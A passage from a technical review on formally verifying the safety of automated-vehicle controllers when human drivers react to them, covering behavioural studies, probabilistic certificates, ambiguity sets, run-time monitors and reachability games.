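Simulators let experimenters control both cars and make one brake hard without endangering anyone. The *Automated-Truck Penetration* paper reviews how well simulator results apply to real roads. One study found no significant difference between the headways people chose in a simulator and on the road, but others found that simulator drivers braked less and reacted more slowly. People wearing headsets typically underestimate distances by about a quarter. The paper concludes that simulators are more trustworthy for comparing conditions than for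 measuring absolute values. A verifier could therefore use the Delft result as evidence that appearance matters, but shouldn't use the 1.5-metre figure in a proof.

### Reactions to how the car moves

Some experiments hid the automation, so participants could react only to motion. Reddy and colleagues describe a field test in which people followed a car without knowing whether its speed profile was automated or human. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) analysed the data and found that the followers' speed varied 18.8 per cent less behind the automated profile, and their acceleration 23.5 per cent less. The test had only nine drivers, but the result is unsurprising because a follower has less to respond to when the car in front drives smoothly.

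Automated cars can lead people to follow more closely or to leave longer gaps, depending on how the automated cars drive. In a simulator study by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2023), the automated cars kept shorter headways than the human-driven ones and were not marked as automated. Participants' median headway was 2.09 seconds in human traffic, 1.70 seconds when half the cars were automated and 1.35 seconds when all of them were. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022) simulated automated cars, also unmarked, that generally left longer gaps, and participants' average headway on the main highway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds. People seem to partly copy the traffic around them. Among cars merging from a ramp, however, the average fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, possibly because the lane there was more congested.

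These changes are several times larger than the 0.15 seconds in Waymo's data. The simulated cars surrounded the participants and drove quite differently from people, whereas a driver behind a single Waymo is mostly in human traffic. The effect of one test car may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of a whole fleet using the same controller.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) compared recognisable and unrecognisable automated cars in a field test with ten drivers. When drivers could recognise the car, those who trusted automation followed it more closely and sceptics kept further back. When they could not, there was no difference. These opposite reactions could cancel out in an average over both groups, leaving it close to zero even if nearly everyone reacted, so finding no average effect does not show that people ignore whether a car is recognisably automated.

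Verification calls for a comparison between two controllers, and comparing an automated car with a human-driven one is only a substitute. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* comes closer by studying both Lyft's and Waymo's cars at junctions without traffic lights. Lyft's cars drove more cautiously, and human drivers often responded to them aggressively. Waymo's cars drove more like people. This suggests that a more cautious controller can make the traffic around it more dangerous, an effect that a proof with a fixed disturbance law can't capture. But the two fleets also differed in their appearance and in the situations they met, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controller. Running two versions of the software in identical cars on the same streets would isolate it.

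### More caution, and fewer crashes

*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey in which pedestrians gave more cautious answers about automated vehicles than about manual ones in all but one scenario. The paper suggests that in the exception, people may have expected automated vehicles to obey traffic rules more strictly. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people do at the kerb, but these count against the prediction, from a simple game-theoretic argument, that every pedestrian will exploit a cautious car.

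Drivers may also act aggressively towards automated vehicles out of anxiety rather than trust. In a supervised online experiment with 36 drivers, Ma and Zhang (2022, *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*) found that those they had classified as aggressive or moderate felt more anxious about automated vehicles than about human-driven ones, and said they were more likely to act aggressively towards them. Drivers who pull in front of an automated vehicle because they trust it will probably do so more often as they gain experience, while those who do it out of anxiety may stop once they are used to such cars. A verifier who sees only that drivers pull in can't tell whether they will do it more or less often in future.

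In a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars in the same areas and years (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). One might expect the opposite if people took more risks around automated cars. The Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often, and their overall rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower. The comparison covered 50 million driverless miles, according to Auto24's *Робот за рулем оказался безопаснее человека* (2026).

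The rates for human drivers came from police reports, while companies have to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars. The researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 per cent of the crashes of highly automated vehicles definitely or possibly met this standard. The figures depend on those judgements, and Waymo's cars may also have used different streets or driven at different times of day from the average human driver in the same area. This seems unlikely to explain all of the 68 per cent difference, though it could matter more for the 40 per cent one.

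Drivers can follow more closely and still have fewer rear-end crashes. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the distance the following driver travels before reacting. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in time with a gap of either 2.38 or 2.23 seconds. The shorter gap makes a difference only if he takes about 2.3 seconds to react, perhaps because he is looking at his phone.

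The rate of rear-end crashes also depends on how often the lead car brakes. It is roughly the number of times per mile that the lead car brakes hard, multiplied by the chance that the follower fails to stop. Suppose drivers follow an automated car so closely that this chance rises by a fifth, but the automated car brakes hard only half as often as a human driver. Then its rear-end crash rate is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the human rate, a reduction of 40 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they give the same reduction that Teoh and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer in traffic, but it can't show whether people follow them more closely.

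A short cut-in works differently, because the automated car is behind and can restore the gap itself. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymos in the recordings slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h and the human drivers by 1.42 km/h. A controller that brakes reliably can probably compensate for a good deal of opportunistic driving by others. Whether it can compensate enough depends on the controller as well as the other drivers, so engineers can't assume that a new controller will have the same crash rate around the same drivers.

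Many of the crashes that involve automated cars are rear-end collisions, but this doesn't show that automated cars are hit from behind more often than human-driven ones, as people sometimes conclude. Reddy and colleagues cite a study in which the most common crash between an automated and a human-driven vehicle was a human driver running into a stationary automated car, but that is a share of crashes, not a rate per mile. If Waymo's overall crash rate is 68 per cent lower than human drivers' and its rate of being hit from behind is 40 per cent lower, then being hit from behind makes up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes as of theirs (0.60 divided by 0.32).

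### Adaptation over months

Very little is known about how people's behavior changes over months of sharing the road with automated cars. The four drives in the truck experiment together typically took 46 minutes. Participants in the Dutch field test met the apparently automated car six times. Those who slowed down behind it before overtaking left progressively less room when they pulled back in, but those who overtook without slowing did not. Both Soni and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues call for longer studies.

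Six encounters may be far too few. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's expectation moves a tenth of the way towards what she has just seen at each encounter, so six encounters complete on average only 47 per cent of the adjustment. If real drivers learn at a similar speed, an afternoon's experiment will underestimate how much they eventually change. It could instead overestimate the change if people react to the novelty of a car with a scanner on its roof and later stop noticing it.

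Recorded traffic covers longer periods, but a nine-second recording doesn't show whether a driver who cuts in sees Waymos every day or has never seen one. Crash statistics combine both kinds of driver and often several versions of the software. To measure adaptation, researchers would need to record the same streets for months before and after a software update, with no change in the cars' appearance, and compare them with similar streets where the software didn't change. Waymo's switch to more assertive driving was an opportunity for such a study, and the company presumably has the recordings.

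## Where the probabilistic proof fails and how it can be repaired

A driver who reacts to an automated car breaks the certificate argument at one line. To find that line, let x be the present state, x' the next one, and h the history so far, meaning all past states, actions and disturbances. The argument goes like this:

1. V is never negative. It is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most ε at every initial state.
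2. At every state x outside the unsafe set, the average of V(f(x, π(x), w)) over draws of w from the law μ is at most V(x).
3. Given the history h, the expected value of V(x') is this same average.
4. So whatever has happened up to now, the expected value of V at the next step is at most its present value.
5. A non-negative quantity with that property, starting at ε or below, reaches 1 with probability at most ε.

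Line 3 fails because it requires independence. If another driver picks the law after seeing the history, the expected value of V(x') is an average over the driver's law, whereas line 2 is about an average over μ. Lines 1, 2 and 5 are still true, but line 4 no longer follows from them.

### A gap that shrinks too often

Suppose the gap between an automated car and another car starts at 10 units and changes by one unit at each step. It shrinks with probability 0.4 and otherwise grows, and the cars collide if it reaches 0. The function V = (2/3)^gap is a certificate. V is multiplied by 3/2 when the gap shrinks and by 2/3 when it grows, so its expected next value, 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1 times the present value, is unchanged. Since V is 1 at a collision and (2/3)^10 at the start, the collision probability is at most (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 per cent, which is also its exact value.

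The other driver can now react. The table gives the true collision probability for four drivers and the factor by which the expected value of V changes in one step.

| Chance that the gap shrinks | Collision probability | Expected change in V = (2/3)^gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 at every gap | 1.7% | none |
| 0.5 at gaps of 5 or less, otherwise 0.4 | 4.9% | × 1.083 at gaps of 5 or less |
| 0.45 at every gap | 13.4% | × 1.042 |
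| 0.5 at every gap | 100% in the long run | × 1.083 |

The 4.9 per cent is the probability that the gap falls to 5, multiplied by the probability c of a collision from there. The gap falls to 5 with probability (2/3)^5, or 13.2 per cent. From 5, with even odds, it reaches 0 before 6 with probability 1/6. Otherwise it reaches 6, and from 6 it returns to 5 with probability 2/3. So c = 1/6 + (5/6)(2/3)c, which gives c = 3/8, and 3/8 of 13.2 per cent is 4.9 per cent.

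In most encounters the gap stays above 5, so this driver behaves exactly as the model predicts. But he collides almost three times as often as the certificate allows.

### Proving the inequality for every law in a set

A verifier can repair the argument by proving more in line 2. Let D be an ambiguity set, a set of laws meant to contain everything that the other driver might do in one step. The new condition is

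E_μ[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) for every law μ in D

at every state outside the unsafe set, where E_μ is the average over draws of w from μ.

Now let the driver choose. At each step he looks at the whole history, and at the ego car's action too if he likes, and picks a law from D. The inequality covers whichever law he picks, so the expected next value of V, given the history, is at most its present value. That is line 4, and line 5 follows as before. The probability of failure is therefore at most ε against every rule by which the driver might choose, including rules that depend on a grudge, on learning, or on a copy of the ego controller's network. He may know everything except how the next random draw will turn out. (A full proof also needs his rule to be measurable, a technical condition that excludes only pathological rules.)

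For the gap walk, suppose the probability of shrinking can be anything from 0.4 to 0.45 at each step. The function V = (9/11)^gap works. At 0.45, its expected next value is 0.45 × 11/9 + 0.55 × 9/11 = 1 times the present value, and at 0.4 it is 0.98 times. This factor is linear in the probability, so it is at most 1 everywhere in between. The bound is (9/11)^10, or 13.4 per cent, and no valid bound can be lower, because a driver who always chooses 0.45 produces exactly that risk. Letting the other driver vary the probability by five percentage points therefore raises the certified risk nearly eightfold.

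The set can differ between states, which helps if the verifier knows where drivers react. If the chance of shrinking is at most 0.5 at gaps of 5 or less and at most 0.4 above, one valid certificate equals 1 − gap/8 up to a gap of 5 and (3/8)(2/3)^(gap−5) beyond it. This again gives 4.9 per cent. But if the set allows 0.5 at every gap, a driver who always chooses 0.5 is certain to collide eventually, so no certificate can give a useful bound without a time limit. Over an encounter of 20 steps, the same driver collides with a probability of only 2.7 per cent.

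Checking the new condition need not be much harder than checking the old one. If the verifier has a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each possible next state, it can find the worst law with a simple procedure described in the tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). It ranks the next states from most to least dangerous, gives each its lowest permitted probability, and then raises the probabilities to their upper limits in that order until the total reaches 1. The method of Badings and colleagues uses a fixed list of probabilities. A verifier could probably replace that list with a list of intervals and keep most of the rest of the method.

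The repair also works for sharper inequalities. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses Freedman's inequality instead of Ville's and gets a stronger bound for a range of parameters. Freedman's inequality accounts for how much the random steps vary. Like Ville's, it uses expectations given the history, so a reacting driver should not invalidate the bound if the bound's conditions hold for every law in D.

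### Designing a controller against a chosen law

Engineers can also use an ambiguity set to design the controller, which is called distributionally robust synthesis. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats control as a game. At each step the controller chooses an action. An adversary sees the state and the action, then chooses the disturbance's probability distribution from the ambiguity set. The disturbance is then drawn at random from that distribution, whereas in the games of the next section the opponent chooses the disturbance itself. The controller is designed to maximise the reach-avoid probability it can guarantee within a fixed number of steps.

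Their ambiguity set contains every law within a distance θ of a nominal law, which usually comes from recorded disturbances. The Wasserstein distance between two laws measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. In the gap walk, raising the chance of shrinking from 0.4 to 0.45 means moving 0.05 of probability from +1 to −1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. A radius θ of 0.1 therefore gives the 13.4 per cent bound above. A radius of 0.2 allows the chance of shrinking to reach 0.5, which raises the long-run bound to 100 per cent.

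Chen and colleagues solve the game backward from the last step. Let v be the probability that the controller can guarantee from each state with k steps left. With k + 1 steps left, at a safe state outside the target, the guaranteed probability is

max over u, min over μ in D, of E_μ[v(f(x, u, w))]

and they prove that repeating this calculation gives the best probability that any controller can guarantee. The minimum ranges over infinitely many laws, but an equivalent problem is finite in all but its constraints. In this version, the adversary may replace each recorded disturbance with a worse one, at a price λ that depends on how far it moves. The computer then searches over the action and the price.

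With θ = 0 the controller relies entirely on the data, and with a very large θ it guards against the worst single disturbance at every step. An engineer can choose any value in between, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For problems that require staying safe but not reaching a target, Chen and colleagues offer a method based on certificates that needs less computation. It works well for polynomial systems, so most neural controllers would first have to be approximated by polynomials.

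### The price of choosing afresh

Chen and colleagues consider both an adversary that can change the law at every step and a law that is fixed but unknown. In the second case the game is pessimistic because it allows changes that never happen. They accept this because letting the adversary choose again at each step makes each step a small, separate problem. With a single law, the computer would have to consider the law's effects at every state and step at once, since a law that does harm at one gap might do good at another.

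The certified bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose there are two kinds of driver, and no driver changes kind. One kind shrinks the gap with probability 0.5 at gaps of 1 to 5, and the other does so at gaps of 6 to 10. At all other gaps, each shrinks it with probability 0.4. Their collision probabilities are 4.9 and 10.8 per cent respectively. A certificate that satisfies the inequality for both kinds of driver at every gap also covers a driver who shrinks the gap with probability 0.5 at all gaps from 1 to 10, and who collides with probability 23.1 per cent. The certified bound therefore cannot be lower than 23.1 per cent, even though no such driver exists.

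*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains where the extra risk comes from. It calls a set of laws rectangular if the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other. The two kinds of driver do not form a rectangular set, but adding every mixture of their habits makes it one. The paper proves that an adversary who sees the state and the action, and chooses afresh from the history, does exactly as much harm as the worst single law in the enlarged set. The proof is for finite models with discounted rewards and a controller without memory. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) had proved a similar result for the probability of ever reaching a given set of states, which is the kind of probability a safety certificate bounds.

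If the set is already rectangular, the other driver's memory adds nothing to the worst case, which is why the driver who always chose 0.45 was as bad as any strategic driver with the same limits. Rectangularity also makes the worst case easier to compute. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet et al., 2025) presents a method that alternates between calculating the probabilities under one law and switching to the law that is worst given those probabilities. In the paper's experiments, this took far fewer rounds than the theoretical maximum. Without rectangularity or some similar structure, even approximating the worst case is NP-hard, as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

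The enlarged set may accurately describe drivers who react. One driver can hang back at a gap of 8 and push in at a gap of 4 because of something the ego car did in between, and the ego car may also meet several drivers in one run. The bound of 23.1 per cent is too pessimistic only if drivers have stable habits that are known during verification.

It can also matter whether the adversary sees the ego controller's action before choosing. The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which an adversary who sees the action can reduce the controller's expected reward to 55, while one who has to choose first can reduce it only to 75. But hiding the action protects only a controller that chooses at random. The networks in this field usually give one fixed action for each state, so anyone who knows the network and the state can work out the action in advance.

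### Monitoring a certificate at run time

A proof depends on a model, so Giacobbe and colleagues have built a monitor that checks on the road whether the model still holds. A single rise in V is weak evidence that it doesn't, because V often rises by chance even when the certificate is valid. The monitor therefore adds up evidence by placing imaginary bets that V will rise. It starts with a wealth of 1, stakes part of it at each step, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. As long as V does not rise in expectation, the bets cannot make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

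In the gap walk, a monitor could stake a quarter of its wealth at each step. Its wealth then grows by a quarter when the gap shrinks and falls by a sixth when the gap grows. If the gap shrinks with probability 0.4, the expected change in wealth is zero.

Giacobbe and colleagues assume a Markov process, but their limit on false alarms uses only expectations given the observed history. The probability of an alarm before the first real violation should therefore remain at most 5 per cent even if the driver remembers and learns. A monitor can also check a certificate that covers an ambiguity set, in which case an alarm is evidence that the driver's behaviour has left the set.

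Detection is much weaker. Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on several simulated systems, with 50 runs each. In a model of a building with an 8 per cent heating loss, the best monitor detected the violation in every run, but after a median of 3,043 observations. Monitors that did not give extra weight to observations from similar states never detected it. In another system, weakening the controller's action by 5 per cent violated the certificate at every step, but every monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs. When the monitors were tested on 16 neural controllers from Badings and colleagues with altered dynamics, the best one raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs.

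These delays matter more on a road than in a heating system. Suppose the other driver shrinks the gap with probability 0.5 at every step. If collisions did not end the run, the monitor that stakes a quarter of its wealth would take about 150 steps on average to raise an alarm. But the cars collide before the alarm in about 14 per cent of runs, and in another 5 per cent the alarm comes only at the moment of collision. If the gap shrinks ten steps in a row, the cars collide, but the monitor's wealth has reached only 9.3.

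A driver who becomes dangerous only at gaps of 5 or less is even harder to detect. When the gap gets that small, it stays there for only about 11 steps on average before a collision or a final escape, which is too few to reliably tell a probability of 0.5 from 0.4. A company could pool the records of its whole fleet and bet only at small gaps, but it would need around a hundred encounters, and about five would end in a collision.

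Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm, and Giacobbe and colleagues leave methods of repair to future work. Because drivers react to the controller, switching to a backup may change their behaviour again. A verifier would have to certify the backup for an ambiguity set wide enough to include drivers who are already behaving unexpectedly.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

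If the other driver's behaviour has changed only in some known part of the state space, the old certificate can still give a bound. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) derives one without any information about the new behaviour, by treating a run as failed as soon as the system enters the changed region. V rarely reaches high values, so if it is high throughout the region, the system rarely gets there.

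The repair uses a scaled certificate, C, which is at most 1 at the start. If the old guarantee was a probability ρ of success, the new one is the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m, where m is the lowest value of C in the changed region. This is provably the best guarantee the old certificate can give if nothing is known about the region. In the gap walk, C = (2/3)^(gap−10). If the behaviour at gaps of 5 or less is unknown, m is (3/2)^5, or about 7.6, and the probability of a collision is at most 13.2 per cent, which is the probability of ever reaching a gap of 5.

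The 13.2 per cent bound covers the driver whose true figure is 4.9 per cent and one who always closes in once the gap is 5. Because the argument stops at the first entry into the region, the bound also covers a driver who behaves normally until the first close approach and dangerously at every gap from then on. No other method in this section gives as much protection with so few assumptions about the driver.

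Lutz and colleagues tested VeRecycle on a simulated robot that crosses nine rooms, one of which has changed so that its dynamics are unknown. A separate certificate covers each move from room to room, so the robot can take a different route. Averaged over seven choices of the changed room, VeRecycle guaranteed a success probability of 0.38, compared with 0.42 for retraining from the old certificates and 0.20 for training from scratch. A new certificate took about 15 minutes to train, roughly a thousand times as long as VeRecycle needed.

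The method requires that nothing has changed outside the region before the system first enters it. A slippery floor satisfies this, because water in one room does not affect the robot's wheels in another. Drivers may violate it, because they can anticipate what the car will do later. If engineers change how the car brakes at gaps below 5, a driver who has learned about the change may behave differently at a gap of 8. The changed region then has to include 8. If it has to include the starting gap of 10, m is 1 and the guaranteed probability of safety falls to zero.

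### How large the set must be

The main objection to all of these repairs is that data gathered under the old controller do not show how large the ambiguity set must be. The guarantee in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) holds if the true law lies in the set, which is centred on an estimate from independent samples. More samples improve the estimate of how people behaved around the old controller, but the proof has to cover how they will behave around the new one.

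Suppose engineers record a million steps of the gap walk and the gap shrinks in 40.0 per cent of them. The sampling error is about 0.1 of a percentage point, so they use a set of probabilities from 0.399 to 0.401, which gives a bound of 1.8 per cent. If drivers shrink the gap 45 per cent of the time around the new controller, the true figure is 13.4 per cent. Recording ten million steps would narrow the set and make the engineers more confident, but the bound would be just as wrong. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) describes earlier work that learns an ambiguity set from data to verify a system. That approach has the same problem whenever the controller changes after the data are collected.

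One answer is to use a larger set when the controller changes more. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) reviews optimisation models in which the set's centre or radius depends on the decision, though it calls the literature on decisions that affect probabilities "sparse". A verifier could set the radius to θ + L·d, where θ covers sampling error, d measures how much the new controller differs from the old one, and L is how strongly people react to such differences. This form is sensible, but the old logs contain no information about L because d was zero throughout. Engineers can estimate L only by running at least two controllers among real people, which raises further statistical problems.

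The verifier can also calculate how far behaviour could shift before the guarantee fails. If the collision probability must be at most 5 per cent, the gap walk meets that requirement as long as the gap's chance of shrinking is no more than about 0.425. The proof then depends on an explicit conduct assumption, a stated limit on what other agents do, and regulators can argue about whether 0.425 is realistic. This is more honest than giving a single figure of 1.7 per cent, though it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Simulator studies of mixed traffic also suggest that a margin that is ample for one test car may be too small for a fleet.

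No behavioural data are needed if the disturbance set contains everything that other vehicles can physically do. Wu and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, a system has a positive probability of staying in a bounded safe set forever only if that set contains a robustly invariant set, a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Inside such a region, the system is safe whatever the probabilities of the disturbances, and so however other vehicles react. The gap walk has no such region, since ten shrinking steps in a row are always possible from a gap of 10. It can stay safe forever only because the gap can grow without limit, which is impossible in real traffic.

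## Treating the other agent as an opponent

A robot and a person meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps to the left or right, as seen from one end of the corridor, and they collide if both choose the same side. The robot chooses by flipping a coin. If the person does too, they collide half the time. A hostile person who sees the robot's choice and then blocks it collides every time, while an obliging person who takes the free side never does. All three people go left half the time, so a verifier could not infer anything about the risk from how often people go left.

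A verifier who doesn't know what kind of person the controller will meet can assume a hostile one. The encounter then becomes a zero-sum game in which the other agent tries to make the ego controller fail. Hardly any driver or pedestrian would try to do this, but a controller that is safe against the worst choice is safe against every other choice, so the proof requires no data on how people choose. It requires only limits on what they can do, such as how hard a car can brake or how fast a person can walk. These limits are usually easier to find than the limits on probabilities that define an ambiguity set.

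### Who sees whose move

The hostile person always succeeds because she moves second. Game theorists use the term information pattern for what each player knows when choosing. The table gives the collision probability for two robots under several information patterns.

| Other person | Robot flips a coin | Robot always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hostile, sees the robot's step before choosing | 1 | 1 |
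| Hostile, steps at the same moment but knows the robot's program | 1/2 | 1 |
| Obliging, sees the robot's step before choosing | 0 | 0 |

The upper value of a game like this is the lowest collision probability that the robot can guarantee if it moves first and the opponent sees its move. In the corridor the upper value is 1. The lower value is the highest collision probability that the opponent can force if she moves first, which is 0 because the robot just takes the other side. Seeing the other player's move never hurts, so the upper value is never below the lower one. If both players may randomise and neither sees the other's choice in time, both values are 1/2, since either player can guarantee that probability by flipping a coin to choose a side.

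Most trained networks are deterministic, like the robot that always goes left. An opponent who knows the network can therefore predict its action, so letting the opponent move second does not make the worst case any worse. Engineers could add a coin flip to the controller, but in the corridor this would only reduce the worst-case collision probability from 1 to 1/2, which is still too high to certify.

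### A game with noise in it

Most encounters involve chance as well as other people's choices. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues (2011), in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, argue that when rational agents compete, it is "no longer sufficient to simply model adversarial actions as random noise". They set up a game that includes both, and Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013), in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, give the full proofs. In the notation used so far, the plant follows

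x' = f(x, u, d, ν)

where u is the ego controller's action, d is the other agent's action and ν is independent noise. At each step the controller sees the state x and chooses u. The opponent sees x and u and chooses d. Only then does chance draw ν.

Let v_k(x) be the reach-avoid probability that the controller can guarantee from state x with k steps left. It is 1 in the target set and 0 in the unsafe set. With no steps left it is 0 everywhere outside the target. At every other state,

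v_{k+1}(x) = max over u, min over d, of E[v_k(f(x, u, d, ν))]

where E is the average over ν. The recursion has the same form as that of Chen and colleagues, except that the opponent chooses an action instead of a probability law. A controller that always picks the maximising u succeeds with at least this probability, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who always picks the minimising d holds every controller to at most this probability. The result is therefore exact for this information pattern, provided that the transition probabilities vary continuously with both players' actions or that each player has only finitely many actions.

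Remembering the past doesn't let the opponent make the worst case any worse, just as with a rectangular ambiguity set. The opponent also doesn't have to be rational, as Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*.

Ding and colleagues solve a small example by hand. In one of its two modes, the state is a single number x, and the next state is 2x + u + d + ν. The controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d, both between −1 and 1, and ν is random noise distributed uniformly over the same range. The controller has one step to bring the state within 1/4 of zero. From x = 0.3, its best action is u = −0.6, which cancels 2x. The opponent then chooses d = 1 or d = −1, and the controller succeeds with probability 12.5 per cent.

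If d were random noise, spread evenly from −1 to 1, the same controller would succeed about 23 per cent of the time. If the opponent had to move first, the controller could respond to her push and would succeed 25 per cent of the time. If she could see ν before choosing, she could always make the controller miss. A verifier therefore has to be careful about what it assumes the other agent may know, including about the noise.

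In the larger example in the same paper, two aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart for two and a half minutes. Ding and colleagues treat the wind as noise and the other pilot as the opponent, who chooses every 15 seconds whether to turn left, turn right or fly straight. The calculation gives a map of the worst-case probability of a conflict and a policy for when to start an evasive turn. Outside the region where that probability reaches 1 per cent, an aircraft that follows the policy keeps its distance with a probability of at least 99 per cent, whatever the other pilot does.

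This seems a good way to divide the uncertainty. Wind doesn't respond to an aircraft's manoeuvres, so measurements of it remain valid when the controller changes. A pilot might respond, so the analysis assigns no probability law to his actions.

### The game in continuous time

Real vehicles move continuously, and their drivers can brake at any moment. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) solves the game in continuous time, without noise. The state now changes at a rate f(x, u, d). Let ℓ(x) be a function, such as the gap between two cars, that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. The game starts at a time t < 0 and ends at time 0.

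Let φ(x, t) be the lowest value that ℓ reaches during the game if it starts at x and both sides play as well as they can. This function solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

∂φ/∂t + min{0, max over u, min over d, of ∇φ · f(x, u, d)} = 0, with φ(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ∂φ/∂t is the rate at which φ changes as the starting time moves later.
- ∇φ is the gradient, a list of how fast φ rises with each state variable.
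- ∇φ · f is the rate at which φ changes as the system moves. The controller chooses u to make it as high as possible, and the opponent responds with the d that makes it as low as possible.
- The minimum with 0 means that a longer game can lower φ but never raise it. Without it, a car that had driven into a pedestrian and out the other side would count as safe.

The states where φ(x, t) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable set. The opponent can force a failure before time 0 from any of these states, which Mitchell and colleagues say may "already be doomed". From any other state, the controller can stay safe.

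Car-following gives a case that needs no computer. Let s be the gap and c the closing speed, meaning how much faster the ego car is than the car in front. The ego car can brake at up to A, and the lead car at up to B, with B smaller than A. If the game is long enough and neither car comes to a stop first, the solution for a positive closing speed is

φ = s − c²/(2(A − B))

To check it, suppose both cars brake as hard as they can. The gap s shrinks at the closing speed c. Because c falls at the rate A − B, the term c²/(2(A − B)) also shrinks at the rate c. The two changes cancel, so φ stays constant, as the equation requires.

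If the ego car can brake at A = 8 m/s², the lead car can brake at up to B = 6 m/s², and the closing speed is 5 m/s, the ego car needs a gap of more than 6.25 metres. If the verifier can rely on the lead car never braking harder than 2 m/s², about 2.1 metres is enough. Both figures ignore reaction time. They hold however the lead driver decides when to brake, even if he is reacting to the ego car.

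Mitchell and colleagues compare four information patterns: both players fix their whole plans in advance, both respond to the current state, the opponent also sees the controller's current action, or the opponent also sees all of the controller's future actions. They use the third, partly because it is easier to turn into an equation and partly because any error then makes the unsafe set too large, never too small. The Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the resulting advantage for the opponent as small. The advantage determines the outcome in the corridor example, but it is zero in the car-following example, because the two cars' accelerations add up and the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference.

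*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2005 theorem needs another condition: the velocities the opponent can produce at a given state and control must form a convex set. For example, an opponent who can push hard to the left and hard to the right must also be able to push gently or not at all.

In their counterexample, a system moves forward at a constant speed towards an obstacle that is a single point. The controller can push it sideways at any speed up to 1, but the opponent has to push at exactly 1 in one direction or the other. When the obstacle is straight ahead, the equation gives φ = 0, so according to the old theorem the controller can't guarantee avoiding a collision. But it can, by waiting until the opponent, who can't stand still, pushes the system off its collision course. The controller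 then pushes at full speed in the same direction, and the opponent can only stop the system from moving further sideways. In this example the mistake only leads to a safe position being classified as unsafe, and Hirsch and colleagues say that it is not an immediate concern for practitioners.

The equation above is only about avoiding unsafe states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) extends the approach to games in which the controller also has to reach a target.

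### When the controller is already fixed

Solving these games produces a controller and a proof of its safety at the same time. If a neural controller is already trained, u is always π(x), so there is no maximisation over u and only the opponent still has a choice.

Without noise, a verifier can then compute a sequence of sets, one for each time step. The first set contains every possible initial state, and each later set contains every state that the system can reach in one step from the previous set under some permitted d. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the number of steps computed.

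The calculation covers every possible reaction without modeling how anyone reacts. However a driver decides, he produces some sequence of actions, and the sets include the results of every permitted sequence. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains the worst-case disturbance in the same way. The disturbance doesn't have to react to the controller, because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst. So the standard tools for bounded disturbances already prove safety among reactive agents, as long as the agents stay within the bounds.

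This no longer works if the model contains noise or the controller randomises. In the corridor, a person who commits to either side beforehand collides with the coin-flipping robot half the time, but a person who reacts to the coin collides every time. A verifier who checked every fixed plan for the other person would therefore report a risk of 1/2 when the true worst case is 1. With noise, the verifier needs to take the minimum over d at every state, as in the recursion of Ding and colleagues.

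How much a proof covers depends on what d is allowed to be. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual friendly competition for tools that verify neural controllers. Four tools competed on 12 benchmarks, three of which involve another vehicle. In all three, the other vehicle has no choice about how it acts. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, for example, it is passive.

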